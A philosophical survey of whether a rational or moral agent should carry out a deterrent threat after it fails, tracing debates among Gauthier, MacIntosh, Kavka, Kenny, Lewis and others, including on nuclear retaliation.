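Dean mentions a consideration in favor of resoluteness that some people will find persuasive. An agent that follows a useful policy against its immediate interest faces these awkward choices only when somebody has misjudged it. If the attacker never made mistakes, a resolute defender would get 0 and never have to retaliate, while a sophisticated defender would get −50 even though everyone had understood everyone else perfectly. This makes resoluteness look better, but the defender's problem after an attack arises because somebody did make a mistake.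 Updateless decision theories reach a verdict similar to Gauthier's and McClennen's because they have an agent choose its whole policy from the standpoint it had before its observations, where retaliating if attacked looks best.

### Reassessing the commitment after an attack

Vorobej, in *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), criticised Gauthier's theory on its own terms. He assumed that the defender is free to reconsider, setting aside cases in which some external factor has fixed the response in advance. As MacIntosh reconstructs the argument, Vorobej granted that a disposition is rational if having it maximises expected utility, and that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.

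Before an attack, the disposition to retaliate passes this test. After an attack, the defender can apply the test again, and now the disposition not to retaliate is the one that pays. So by Gauthier's own principles it is rational not to retaliate. Gauthier also held that it is rational to intend only what it would be rational to do, so the intention to retaliate was never rational. Vorobej thus used Gauthier's link between intention and act to argue in the opposite direction, from the irrationality of the act to the irrationality of the intention.

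Gauthier answered that the defender would be counting the attack twice, because it had already considered the chance of failure when it chose its disposition. Dean similarly found it "perverse" to say that a policy becomes wrong when the situation for which it was the best policy arises. Dean agreed that other changes could make a policy wrong, such as people becoming much harder to read.

Dean's point holds for policies that suit the situation they are meant for. Carrying an umbrella in case of rain does not become a mistake when it rains. But the disposition to retaliate was best only for a defender that might still avoid an attack, and that situation has ended. MacIntosh answered the charge of double counting in much the same way. Deterrence and retaliation were both possible when the defender chose its disposition, but now deterrence is impossible, and retaliation is certain unless the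 defender changes its disposition.

He also argued that Gauthier's rule gives conflicting instructions. Suppose the defender chooses its disposition on Monday, the attack comes on Tuesday morning, and any retaliation would take place that afternoon. Under the rule, the defender should become disposed to retaliate on Monday, then become disposed not to just after the attack. If it makes retaliation unavoidable on Monday, it cannot follow the rule on Tuesday. Gauthier could say that only Monday's choice counts, but MacIntosh could find no reason for this that was not ad hoc. Tuesday's choice is closer to the act, and the defender makes it knowing that the threat has failed.

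Perhaps the defender should use its existing disposition to judge whether to change it. Dropping the disposition to retaliate would not express that disposition, so by this standard the defender should keep it. MacIntosh asked why the defender should still use this standard. Gauthier's only reason for calling the disposition rational was that having it was beneficial, and it no longer is. Gauthier could add that threats won't work if defenders are free to drop the disposition once attacked. That is true, but it shows only that a disposition that stayed rational after the attack would be useful, not that one exists.

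The objection also threatens Gauthier's account of promises. A person's disposition to keep agreements may persuade a partner to cooperate first. Once the partner has done so, the person may benefit from becoming someone who breaks agreements. MacIntosh later called this the "reversion problem". Parfit raised a similar problem. If a disposition has to be useful at the time of acting, Gauthier avoids absurd results such as requiring the man in the coconut case to let himself be blown up. But people may then break any promise that they can break quickly and in secret, and Gauthier wanted to show that keeping such promises was rational. MacIntosh reports that Gauthier replied in a letter that agents whose commitments revert do not deliberate in the most advantageous way, because others will know that their commitments are empty. MacIntosh agreed, but doubted that an agent could avoid this by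 deliberating differently while its aims stayed the same.

Gauthier suggested at one point that the defender need not reconsider and simply acts on its policy. Such an agent might well retaliate, and there may have been good reasons for becoming one. But its commitment lasts because it doesn't reconsider, so the commitment has not survived reflection.

### MacIntosh's attempt to save Gauthier's conclusion

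In 1991, MacIntosh worried that Vorobej's argument was too quick, and looked for an account of intention that would let Gauthier escape it. An intention might be a kind of promise to oneself, but a defender who cares only about minimising harm has no wish to keep promises for their own sake. It might be a decision to treat one consideration as conclusive, but the defender has no reason to keep treating it that way after the attack. It might also be a refusal to deliberate further, but after the attack the defender would do better to start deliberating.

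The most promising idea was to treat the disposition as an irrevocable mechanism, like a doomsday machine in the defender's head. Unlike Vorobej's defender, this one can't drop its disposition. Installing the mechanism can be rational because it is very likely to prevent an attack and unlikely to go off. MacIntosh even found an argument that the retaliation is voluntary, since it is a late part of the act of installing the mechanism.

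MacIntosh did not think this mechanism gave Gauthier what he wanted, a defender that freely and rationally chooses to retaliate after the attack. He compared the case to someone who puts slow poison in another person's soup and has a change of heart after the victim drinks it, when there is no antidote. The poisoner has killed the victim freely, but did not choose after the meal to do so. Similarly, the mechanism makes the defender's commitment last without giving the defender any reason to approve of it. The defender is responsible for the retaliation but would stop it if it could.

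MacIntosh concluded that Gauthier's argument fails on its own terms. He still thought that intending to retaliate and retaliating could both be rational, provided the defender first changed its preferences. At the start, the defender wants only to minimise harm. The best way to do so is to change what it wants, so that it prefers to minimise harm unless it is attacked and prefers retaliation above everything else if it is. After an attack, the defender then most prefers to retaliate, so retaliating is rational on the standard theory. To meet Lewis's point that a new desire might not fit with the others, MacIntosh had the defender revise its entire preference ranking, leaving nothing to outweigh the desire for retaliation.

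This proposal avoids Vorobej's objection. The revised defender no longer has the old preference for minimising harm, so it has no reason to change back after an attack. MacIntosh imagined one exception, in which a well-meaning outsider offers to retaliate on the defender's behalf if the defender becomes a pacifist. The defender should accept, because that would bring about the retaliation it wants. To explain how giving up a preference could satisfy it, MacIntosh pointed out that people can want something to happen without expecting to be there to enjoy it, as when they leave money to their families.

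But MacIntosh's proposal gives up the main point of Gauthier's view. Gauthier held the defender's preferences fixed and tried to show that the plan itself made retaliation rational. MacIntosh's defender retaliates because it wants to, so its plan no longer justifies the act. His proposal also faces a form of his own complaint against Gauthier. Ranking retaliation first would be useful to the defender, but seeing this may not be enough to make the defender want to retaliate. Gauthier did not adopt this solution, and by the time of *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he had stopped defending retaliation after a failed threat.

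## The view that a plan binds only while it leaves the agent better off

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier still held that a rational agent will sometimes carry out a plan even though abandoning it would now leave the agent better off. But he no longer thought it enough that adopting the plan had been expected to benefit the agent. By his new test, an agent should keep a commitment only if it expects that carrying it out will leave it better off than if it had never made the commitment. Most failed threats don't pass this test, unlike most promises that people have good reason to make.

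### Why assurances pass

Gauthier adapted his main example from Hume. Your crops will be ready to harvest next week and your neighbour's a week after that. You would each do better harvesting together than alone, but your neighbour will help you only if they expect you to help them in return, and they can tell when you are lying. You are about to sell your farm and retire to Florida, and you have no particular feeling for your neighbour. Once your own crops are in, you will gain nothing by helping with theirs.

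If you always do whatever is best for you from that point on, you won't return the help, so you can't sincerely say that you will. Your neighbour therefore stays away and you harvest alone. Gauthier thought that someone who reasons like this has misunderstood their reasons. Returning the help is worse for you than taking it and leaving for Florida, but better than harvesting alone, which is what would have happened without your assurance. By the new test you should return the help, and because you can foresee this, you can give the assurance sincerely.

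The test compares honouring an assurance with having given none, rather than with having given the best one available. Suppose you offer $100 for something that is worth more than that to you, when you should have known that the owner would take $50. Once you have the object, you should still pay, because you are better off than if you had made no offer. If you thought that only well-judged offers bound you, an owner who knew this would be unwise to deal with you. But suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow come what may, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. You would have done better to promise nothing. Gauthier called such assurances foolish and, leaving morality aside, thought it rational to break them.

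In the toxin puzzle, getting a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting neither, so by this test you should drink the toxin. Gauthier thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

Parfit's comparison with a useful but false belief applies here too, but Gauthier denied that the cases were parallel. A belief's truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, so a useful belief can be false. Gauthier saw no similar standard for acts that was independent of good deliberation. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting both the acts it makes possible and those it leads to. An agent that would return help can give assurances that other agents can't.

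### Why a single threat fails

Two farms share a lane to the public road. Your neighbour, who lives further along it, plans to stop helping to maintain the shared stretch, expecting that you will look after it alone because you need it. You threaten to let it fall into disrepair. For you, sharing the work is best, doing all of it is second best, and losing the lane is worst. If your neighbour stops helping anyway, carrying out the threat means losing the lane, which is worse for you than maintaining it alone, as you would have done if you had made no threat. The threat therefore fails the test, and you should go on maintaining the lane.

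Gauthier thought this would normally be true of threats that are costly to carry out. You give an assurance to reach a situation in which you will have to honour it, but you make a threat to avoid the situation in which you would have to carry it out. If that situation arises, the threat has already failed.

In the two-move game, retaliating after an attack gives the defender −60. Without the commitment, the attacker would have attacked and the defender would have got −50. Retaliating therefore leaves the defender 10 worse off than if it had never made the commitment, so on this view it may set the commitment aside and do nothing. Suppose instead that the defender had secured peace by sincerely assuring the attacker of a later payment that costs the defender 20. The defender should then pay, because −20 is better than −50.

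An agent that accepts the test can foresee that it wouldn't retaliate, so it can't sincerely threaten to, and it ends up with −50. Gauthier admitted that this was "somewhat embarrassing" for someone who had defended deterrence more than once.

### The failure of a threat as news

The test also excludes some assurances that Gauthier would have liked to keep. In another version of the harvest, working alone is worth 5 to you. Exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 and is otherwise worth nothing, so it averages 6.4, and it seems worth assuring your neighbour that you will return their help. But if you are unlucky, returning it leaves you with 0 instead of 5, so the test rules it out. The only promise you can make is to return the help if you are lucky. That promise is worth 8 on average to your neighbour, who can get 9 by not helping you, so they don't help.

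Gauthier rejected the obvious remedy of going back to the 1984 view, on which you need only ask whether the assurance was a good bet when you gave it. He rejected it for the same reason that he gave up his defence of deterrence. He had once answered critics by pointing out that the defender had already allowed for an attack when it made its plan. He now accepted that even if the situation was exactly as the defender had foreseen, its beliefs must still have changed. When the defender made the threat, it believed that threatening was its best course, but it now knows that the threat has made things worse. A farmer whose neighbour has come to help does not learn that giving the assurance made things worse, because the assurance has worked.

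Gauthier wrote that the earlier belief had turned out to be "mistaken", which is true only in one sense. The defender believed that the commitment had the best prospects. With a 2% chance of attack it did, and one attack doesn't show otherwise. Someone who loses a very favourable bet learns that they would be richer if they hadn't taken it, but not that they judged badly. So Gauthier's argument also needs the claim that an agent's reasons should depend on how a plan has turned out as well as on how promising it was. He supported this by pointing out that the agent made the plan to serve an aim, and acts directly against that aim if it carries on when it can see that the plan is leading to disaster.

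### How a policy can justify one failed threat

An insurer that has sold thousands of contracts can pay a claim and still be better off than if it had never gone into business, even though it would regret the sale if that contract were its only one. Gauthier used similar reasoning to defend carrying out some threats. He described a firm with a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating in a particular case may lose the firm money, even counting the effect on its reputation, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Gauthier thought this was the right comparison because the policy requires the firm both to make threats and to enforce them.

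Suppose the defender faces 100 attackers in turn, and each encounter has the payoffs of the two-move game. Every attacker can see the defender's policy, but none learns what happened in earlier encounters, so retaliating can't build a reputation. The policy deters the first 99 attackers, but the last one attacks anyway. The table compares this case with a single threat and with a policy whose retaliation harms the defender far more.

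| Commitment | Total after retaliating | Total without any commitment | What the defender should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threat to one attacker | −60 | −50 | Nothing |
| Policy covering 100 attackers | −60 | −5,000 | Retaliate |
| Policy covering 100 attackers, with ruinous retaliation | −10,000 | −5,000 | Nothing |

Under the ordinary policy, retaliating against the last attacker still leaves the defender worse off from that point on, since it would finish on −50 if it did nothing. Retaliating passes the test because the policy has already saved the defender so much. Each success saves 50, and each retaliation leaves the defender 10 worse off than suffering an attack without a policy, so one success makes up for as many as five failures. In Selten's chain-store argument, deterrence unravels because the defender has no reason to retaliate in the last encounter. Gauthier's defender retaliates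 even then, so the unravelling doesn't start.

The ruinous policy is what Gauthier called an apocalyptic threat, one whose failure would require the agent to bring utter disaster on itself. Suppose each such threat has one chance in a thousand of failing. Each is worth making, because its expected payoff is −10 and the alternative's is −50. But if one fails, retaliating would lose the defender more than the policy could have saved over the whole series. The defender wouldn't retaliate, so it can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier accepted that a rational agent might therefore be unable to make a threat that would have saved it from serious misfortune.

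This limit can still allow terrible retaliation, because it depends on what would have happened without the policy. If an attack caused the defender a loss of 9,990 and retaliating raised that loss to 10,000, one earlier success at deterrence would be enough for retaliation to fall within the limit.

The hard case involves only one encounter, so the defender has no earlier successes to count. It might try to treat its threat as part of a wider policy, such as keeping every commitment that was worth making. If it had gained 30 from various assurances, it could lose 10 by retaliating and still be ahead. Gauthier would presumably say that this matters only if the defender had really adopted the wider policy. Even then, it is hard to see why gains from earlier assurances should decide whether to retaliate now.

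Parfit made a similar objection to a version of the test that Gauthier had applied to dispositions. In the coconut case, suppose that the man who ignores threats would have died some time ago had he not acquired this disposition. The disposition has made his life go better overall, so by Gauthier's test he should keep the coconut and die. Parfit saw some appeal in this kind of loyalty to promises, but thought it made little sense for threats. His objection also applies to retaliation against the hundredth attacker, since the defender keeps the benefit of the first 99 successes whether or not it retaliates.

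Gauthier suspected that threats might never be rational among fully rational people, because the best response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resisting threats.

### MacIntosh's criticism of both theories

MacIntosh argued in 2013 that the reversion problem also affects Gauthier's 1994 theory. Once your neighbour has helped with your harvest, a new intention to leave without returning the help would pass the theory's test, because you would do better by forming and acting on it than by never forming it.

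Gauthier has a partial answer. If the assurance you gave passes the test, then under his procedure you consider only acts that fit it, which rules out leaving for Florida. But MacIntosh can ask why you should keep using the procedure after your neighbour has helped, when you have already secured its benefits.

MacIntosh also used Gauthier's own standard to argue against the 1994 verdict on threats. If the best way of deliberating is the one that makes an agent's life go best, it seems strange to choose one that accepts a certain disaster to avoid an unlikely one. In the two-move game, an agent that follows the 1994 theory gets −50 for certain, while one that could follow the 1984 theory would expect −1.2. Gauthier replied that a rational agent can't intend to do something irrational, however much it would gain from the intention. MacIntosh answered that this depends on which acts are irrational,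 and the two theories disagree about that.

MacIntosh did not think this settled the matter in favour of the 1984 theory, and he described the choice between the theories as "a tough call". If a defender explains its retaliation by saying that it had to become the kind of agent that keeps its commitments, the explanation "now sounds lame", because being that kind of agent is about to prove catastrophic.

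Part of the difficulty is that agents give something up under either theory. If you return your neighbour's help, you give up the chance to leave early, but you are still better off than if you had given no assurance. A defender that retaliates is not better off for having made its threat. A defender that refuses to threaten knows that it will never have to bring about its own worst outcome, but it gives up an excellent chance of preventing the attack. MacIntosh suggested that agents who follow the 1994 theory in effect choose intentions that make the worst possible outcome as mild as possible, whereas those who follow the 1984 theory choose intentions that maximise expected utility.

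MacIntosh's most serious charge was that the 1994 theory gives contradictory advice. A defender that can't just decide to threaten might arrange for somebody to brainwash it into wanting revenge. The theory recommends this, because the defender's life would go worse otherwise. But the theory counts the resulting intention as irrational, so MacIntosh thought that it also forbids the arrangement. It isn't obvious that this is a contradiction, since Kavka would judge the arrangement and the resulting intention separately. Gauthier can't easily give the same answer, though, because he had criticised his opponents for requiring rational agents to outwit their own rationality. MacIntosh's own solution was still the change of preferences he had proposed in 1991.

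### Whether the agent would regret carrying out the plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that whether an agent should keep to a plan depends partly on how it will later view having done so. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he described someone who likes wine but also wants to work in the evening, and so adopts a policy of drinking only one glass with dinner. Halfway through dinner, they briefly prefer to have a second glass just this once. Bratman thought that a present preference normally overrides an earlier policy, and that following the policy merely because one has it would be "policy worship". But the diner knows they would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. People who make plans usually identify with how they will see things later, so this knowledge can give the diner reason to discount their passing preference.

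The toxin puzzle is the reverse of this. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, Hinchman (2016) explains that, on Bratman's view, an intention about the future is stable only if you expect not to regret carrying it out and expect to regret abandoning it. Under this no-regret condition, you can't even form the intention to drink the toxin, because you expect to regret drinking it and not to regret leaving it alone.

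Deterrence resembles the toxin puzzle here. A defender that retaliates can expect to regret it, because it lost another 10 for nothing. If it does nothing, it may regret the attack but not its own restraint. A policy covering many encounters doesn't change this, because after retaliating against the hundredth attacker, the defender could be glad of the policy and still regret that last retaliation. The no-regret condition is therefore stricter than Gauthier's test. It probably also excludes your assurance to your neighbour, since once you are in Florida, with no feeling for them, you would presumably regret the days you spent in their fields.

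Hinchman objected that expected regret doesn't always matter. Suppose you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents, and you plan to spend a loving week with them first. You expect to regret the visit for the rest of your life, but you can still intend to make it. Hinchman concluded that the relevant regret is regret at having trusted the intention, felt from an imagined later point of view that continues the thinking behind it. This change doesn't help the defender. Unlike the cult member, whose regret comes from new values, the defender would regret retaliating because of the same values that led it to make the threat.

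Bratman also suggested that a general policy may better represent where a person stands than a momentary preference does, because the policy organises their life over time. This seems right for the diner. But the defender's preference for not retaliating isn't momentary, since the defender ranked −50 above −60 before the attack and will continue to do so.

### Whether it can be rational not to reconsider

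Another defence of keeping a commitment is that the agent shouldn't reconsider it at all. Bratman (1999) argued in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* that people need settled plans because they have limited time and attention for reasoning, and because they must be able to predict their own actions to coordinate them.

The philosopher Richard Holton added a reason based on temptation, which he observed often works by "corrupting one's judgement" (quoted in Liberman, *Reconsidering Resolutions*). A smoker who has given up, for example, craves a cigarette and comes to believe that one more would be fine. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton therefore treated weakness of will as a failure to stick to a resolution, often without going against what the person judges best at the time. For him, a resolution combines an intention with a second intention that protects the first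 from such changes of judgement. It gives the smoker a reason not to reconsider, because reconsidering while craving a cigarette is likely to go badly. In *We don't torture* (2017), Holton made a similar case for moral resolutions, which he thought help people overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces.

*Reconsidering Resolutions* presents the objection that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. Holton's account may still describe fairly well what a sensible smoker should do, but it gives much less support to a capable agent whose threat has failed. Such an agent can compare −50 with −60 with almost no effort, and the stakes are high enough to justify far more thought. Being predictable was valuable before the attack, when the attacker was deciding what to do, but in the hard case nobody's later choices depend on it. If the agent reconsiders, Bratman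 would grant the earlier plan only a presumption in its favour, which a clearly better alternative normally overrides.

The defender also has no corrupted judgement for a resolution to guard against, because it already thought retaliation would be useless when it made the commitment. If strong feeling distorts its judgement after an attack, anger is more likely to push it towards retaliating than away from it. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) defends resolutions differently, arguing that a person has reason to take their past self's disagreement seriously. That could help the smoker keep a resolution, because they used to think that even one more cigarette was a bad idea, but the defender's past and present selves agree about every payoff in the game.

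An agent that has reason to distrust its own thinking after an attack might still be right to refuse to reconsider. Schelling noticed that an opponent may supply arguments for abandoning a commitment, and an attacker might go further and interfere with the defender's information or reasoning. A defender that can't rule this out may be wise to ignore any new arguments it then receives. But the defender had accepted the argument against retaliating before the attacker had any opportunity to interfere, so that argument isn't new.

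## The moral form of the problem in nuclear deterrence

In the two-move game, the argument against retaliating is that the defender would lose another 10. A nation already destroyed by nuclear weapons may have almost nothing left to lose. The main argument against retaliation in that case is that it would kill millions of people who had no part in the attack.

Kavka imagined a superpower, nation N, that sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against attack or blackmail by its rival. N expects the threat to work as long as it is sincere, and worries that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. Suppose the rival destroys N in a surprise attack anyway. Retaliating would punish the leaders who ordered the attack and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but it would save nobody in N. It would also kill many millions of civilians, in the attacking country and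 in others, and set back the world's recovery. The fallout and sun-blocking dust might even wipe out humanity. Kavka thought N would therefore have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

### Why rational revenge can still be wrong

A deterrent threat can raise a moral problem even when carrying it out would be rational. Kavka described someone, A, who can prevent B from committing a terrible offence only by sincerely threatening everyone in B's group. A wants serious offenders to suffer and doesn't care what happens to the rest of the group. If B commits the offence anyway, attacking the whole group gives A revenge and harms nothing A cares about. Retaliating is then rational in the usual sense of choosing effective means to one's ends, but it is still wrong because it kills innocent people.

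The two versions coincide for an agent that cares about the victims. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis observed that the rational choice is also the moral choice for someone whose ends are morally good and urgent enough. Such an agent's payoff from retaliating includes the deaths, so when it reconsiders after an attack, it has a far stronger reason not to retaliate than the loss of 10 in the game.

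### Three statements that conflict

The moral version of Kavka's three incompatible statements is:

- Retaliating after the attack would be wrong.
- Forming the intention to retaliate is permissible, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
- If it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is wrong to form the intention to do it in those circumstances.

Kavka called the last statement the Wrongful Intentions Principle, and thought it seemed so obvious that philosophers rarely stated it. Most people think that a would-be murderer whose victim dies of a heart attack first is as bad as one who succeeds, and that someone who gives up a plan to do wrong has corrected a fault. Making the plan conditional seems to change little. Someone who intends to kill a neighbour at the next insult is hardly a better person if the neighbour never insults them again.

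In *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, Steven Lee (1985) pointed out that the rational and moral paradoxes have the same form. In the rational version, he supported the link between threat and act by appealing to credibility, since an opponent won't believe a threat that the threatener would have no reason to carry out. In the moral version, the Wrongful Intentions Principle has to be justified without appealing to credibility, because an enemy can easily believe that a government will do something wrong.

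Kavka's argument for the second statement assumes that when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, people should do whatever can be expected to prevent the most harm. He limited this assumption to cases where people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and where the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He meant the second limit to satisfy people who think such killing is wrong whatever the consequences, since they can accept a small risk of it without accepting the killing itself.

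It follows that it can be right to form an intention to do something one knows would be wrong, which is Kavka's first moral paradox. His second is that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, because it will not intend an act that it has conclusive moral reasons not to do, although a vengeful agent can. This is the moral counterpart of his claim about fully rational agents. So a good agent can't do the right thing here unless it first makes itself worse, which is the subject of his third paradox. This conflicts with the natural idea that the right act is whatever a good person would do.

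### The case that the intention is already wrong

The philosopher Anthony Kenny defended the Wrongful Intentions Principle in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985). He accepted that a condition can sometimes make an intention innocent. For example, it is fine to intend to imprison someone if a court convicts them, because imprisoning them would then be fine. But if nothing could justify a massacre, an enemy attack couldn't justify it either, so intending to commit a massacre if attacked is as bad as intending to commit one unconditionally.

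Kenny rejected the defence that leaders need only keep the option of using nuclear weapons open, without intending to use them. He agreed that this could be enough to deter, but thought that calling something absolutely wrong means saying it isn't an option. Keeping the option open also requires everyone in the chain of command to be ready to carry out the order. Kenny, who admired the military profession, found it horrible that a good serviceman had to be willing to commit murder on a gigantic scale.

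Kenny liked to ask defenders of deterrence what they thought they should do if it failed. If they said they should surrender, he felt they basically agreed with him. He called anyone who sincerely said they would have to carry out the threat "a man with murder in his heart". The question is a good test of whether someone has the commitment at all. A person who already expects to surrender has a clean conscience but lacks the intention that the hard case requires.

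Kavka thought that opponents of deterrence often relied on examples that left out what makes it a hard case. In one, a gunman sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. His intention is wrong even though he expects you to comply. But if you stole the money from him and he needs it at once for an operation to save his child's life, it is much less clear that he shouldn't form the intention. This reply is fair but limited, because the gunman is threatening the person who wronged him, while a nuclear deterrent mostly threatens people who have done nothing wrong.

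In *Nuclear Intentions*, Gerald Dworkin (1985) compared two imaginary defences, each able to turn back half of all incoming missiles. The first, an automatic retaliator, sends them to targets its owner has chosen, in this case the enemy's cities. The second, a bounce-back defence, can only return them to where they came from. Many of the enemy's missiles happen to be near cities, so the two systems might kill the same number of civilians.

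Dworkin thought only the bounce-back defence was permissible. The automatic retaliator uses danger to civilians as a means of deterrence, so if the enemy dispersed its civilians, the owner would have to find a way to aim at them again. The owner of the bounce-back defence only foresees the danger to civilians, and wouldn't need to change anything if the enemy moved its missiles far from any city. Dworkin accepted that his position would also permit a system that deflected missiles onto Switzerland, whose people are no more responsible for the attack than the attacker's own civilians.

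Kavka agreed that the two owners might have different values, since only one would go out of its way to keep civilians in danger, but he denied that this made the automatic retaliator wrong. If dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window even though it could injure people passing by. Staying with it might be heroic, but you don't have to, and it wouldn't be clearly admirable if your family were in the room too.

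The dynamite example doesn't quite answer Dworkin. Throwing the dynamite out would work just as well if the street were empty, so it resembles the bounce-back defence more than the automatic retaliator. Dworkin also thought that people who tolerate road accidents would not tolerate an institution that killed as many people by aiming at them. Kavka replied that people do tolerate private child-rearing, although some parents deliberately injure their children. But the benefits of family life don't depend on those injuries, whereas the deterrent works because it endangers civilians.

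### Whether the wrong lies in the intention or the risk

Some opponents of nuclear deterrence also reject the argument from wrongful intentions. Jeff McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, asked whether its prohibition on wrongful intentions was absolute. If it isn't, the benefits of preventing a nuclear war might outweigh the wrong of having the intention. If it is, a deterrent that never kills anyone is as wrong as destroying cities. McMahan doubted that even the argument's supporters believed this. The American Catholic bishops, for example, were willing to tolerate deterrence for a time, but nobody would tolerate destroying cities for a time.

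McMahan then described two small countries facing the same nuclear-armed enemy. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia believe that retaliating would be wrong and have deliberately avoided deciding what they would do, but they know they might fire under pressure. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack Incertia. Suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would then retaliate 90% of the time, while the figures for Incertia are 5% and 40%. Sinceria then has a 0.9% chance of using its weapons, and Incertia has a 2% chance. Only Sinceria violates the Wrongful Intentions Principle, even though it is less than half as likely as Incertia to commit the massacre.

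McMahan concluded that the wrong lies in risking a massacre, and in authorising others to risk one. This account seems to explain the moral objection better than intention alone does, and it makes the durability of the commitment morally important. A defender that would probably reconsider after an attack is less likely to retaliate. But if the enemy knows this, it is more likely to attack, so the overall risk can rise or fall. Dworkin could still insist that deliberately using civilians as a means is a further wrong, which the size of the risk doesn't measure.

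### The case for carrying out the threat

One could also resolve the conflict by denying that retaliation would be wrong. Gauthier had argued only that it could be rational, but a moral argument could have the same structure. Dworkin, who opposed nuclear retaliation, showed how such an argument might work.

Suppose a government announces that drunk drivers will have to pay into a fund for accident victims. Without the announcement, it would have no right to take money for this purpose from a driver who had hurt nobody. After the announcement it has that right, because the driver knew the rule, could easily have obeyed it and had no right to drive drunk. Dworkin thought that in such cases, what justifies the warning also justifies the penalty. Similarly, leaders who launch a nuclear attack after a clear warning have little ground for complaint if retaliation kills them, but the defender's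 right to retaliate doesn't give it a reason to do so.

This reasoning does not apply to the civilians, who can't prevent the attack. Dworkin considered whether one could justify the threat to them by saying that it made them safer. If nuclear weapons had prevented conventional wars that would have killed even more of them, they might have reason to accept the risk. He doubted that anyone had good evidence for this, and thought that a government could reasonably make such a paternalistic argument only to members of its own moral community.

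Revenge is another possible justification. Lewis objected that nuclear revenge would fall mostly on people who obeyed the Soviet government out of fear, whom he considered its victims. Even in a democracy whose citizens supported the attack, it would fall on infants too. Still, he refused to despise people simply for being vengeful, because he thought the wish to avenge one's compatriots was inseparable from loving them. Dill and Sagan report in *Law, Ethics, and Nuclear Weapons* that few philosophers in the 1980s thought any use of nuclear weapons could be justified.

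### Accepting the intention and rejecting the act

That leaves the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which Kavka concluded needs an exception. People find the principle obvious because they are thinking of ordinary intentions, not deterrent ones. Kavka still thought something was wrong with the deterrent intention and with the character of anyone who had it, but he denied that this made the intention wrong to form.

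Lewis agreed, and asked what one should think of the people who would fire the missiles. If their readiness to retaliate protects the country, they have done the right thing and everyone owes them a great deal. If they are also ready to kill millions of people for nothing, they are "fiends in human shape". Lewis saw no need to combine these judgements, because a person can be admirable in some ways and terrible in others. Only someone who had to send them to heaven or hell would need an overall verdict.

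On this view, an officer does the right thing by refusing to fire once retaliation is clearly useless, even if being ready to fire was right until then. As in the rational version, reflection should end the commitment, unless the officer still has the bad values that made the threat believable.

Dill and Sagan note that philosophers have written much less about this since the 1980s. The recent work tends to concern adopting the commitment more than what to do once deterrence has failed. Alexander Pruss (2025), in *Nuclear deterrence, part I*, assumes that all-out retaliation is wrong and asks whether a leader may still become disposed to it. He imagines that you are trapped in a deadly maze while an expert gives you directions over headphones. There is no time to think, so to get out you must make yourself obey automatically. You would then shoot an innocent person if the expert told you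 to, but you are morally certain that the expert is benevolent and won't. Pruss thinks you may acquire this disposition.

The example shows that an agent can sometimes be right to make itself disposed to do wrong. But the disposition to obey would normally lead to good acts, whereas the disposition to retaliate would normally lead to a massacre. Pruss answers that even all-out retaliation could be permissible in unusual circumstances, for instance if only a few weapons survived and all were aimed at military targets. He is also unsure what to say about a case with a 10% chance that the expert is not so benevolent. Real deterrence carries some such risk, so the maze gives it only limited support.

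### Whether real nuclear deterrence is such a case

All these positions assume that preventing an attack requires an intention to do something terrible and useless, but according to the theory of existential deterrence, it doesn't. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, used the term for deterrence that comes from the weapons' existence. In his words, quoted in *The Logic of Deterrence*, it "rests on uncertainty about what could happen", whatever governments say they will do.

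Lewis (1986), in *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT*, described a burglar outside the house of a man who keeps a tiger. The burglar could try to work out what the tiger would do at each stage of the burglary and whether the risk was worth taking, but a fairly sensible burglar would just stay away. If governments are similarly cautious about nuclear weapons, a country can deter them without convincing anyone that it would retaliate.

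In his earlier essay, Lewis went further and called the paradoxical case "completely bogus" as a description of American nuclear deterrence. He thought no commander could ever know that retaliation was useless. After a large attack, the commander would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of the country was left, whether the enemy had more missiles, or how many people would later die from fallout and disease. A counterattack might destroy some of those missiles or help stop the war, but it might also provoke another attack or kill vast numbers of people for nothing. The commander could therefore intend to counterattack only if it seemed right at the time, and Lewis thought that prospect would be frightening enough to deter an attack.

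Lewis wanted any counterattack to aim at the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons and to spare its cities as far as possible. If tens of millions of people had already died, it would still be worth saving tens of millions more.

The commander's ignorance is a good reason to doubt that the hard case describes a real nuclear war. It doesn't show what an agent should do in the hard case, because with full information N would know that nothing was left to save. A more capable agent would have better information about the damage and the enemy's remaining forces, so it would be more likely to face the hard case.

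Kenny was also much less confident that a counterattack could be limited. In a British government exercise, a simulated Soviet attack hit five targets around the edge of London and none in inner London, but still killed about five million people in the London area within two months. Kenny added that an enemy might hold back from attacking cities only because it feared for its own. The threat to massacre civilians would then still be preventing the worst, even though nobody admitted to making it. Lewis replied that the commander could not recognise an all-out attack as one, and so even then would never need to intend useless revenge.

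### Kavka's doubts about two gentler policies

Kavka examined two policies that might deter without an immoral intention. Under Scrupulous Retaliation, which is close to what Lewis recommended, a country intends to respond only with limited strikes on military and economic targets far from population centres. Under No Intention, the country keeps its weapons and its plans for using them, but its leaders put off deciding whether to retaliate until an attack happens.

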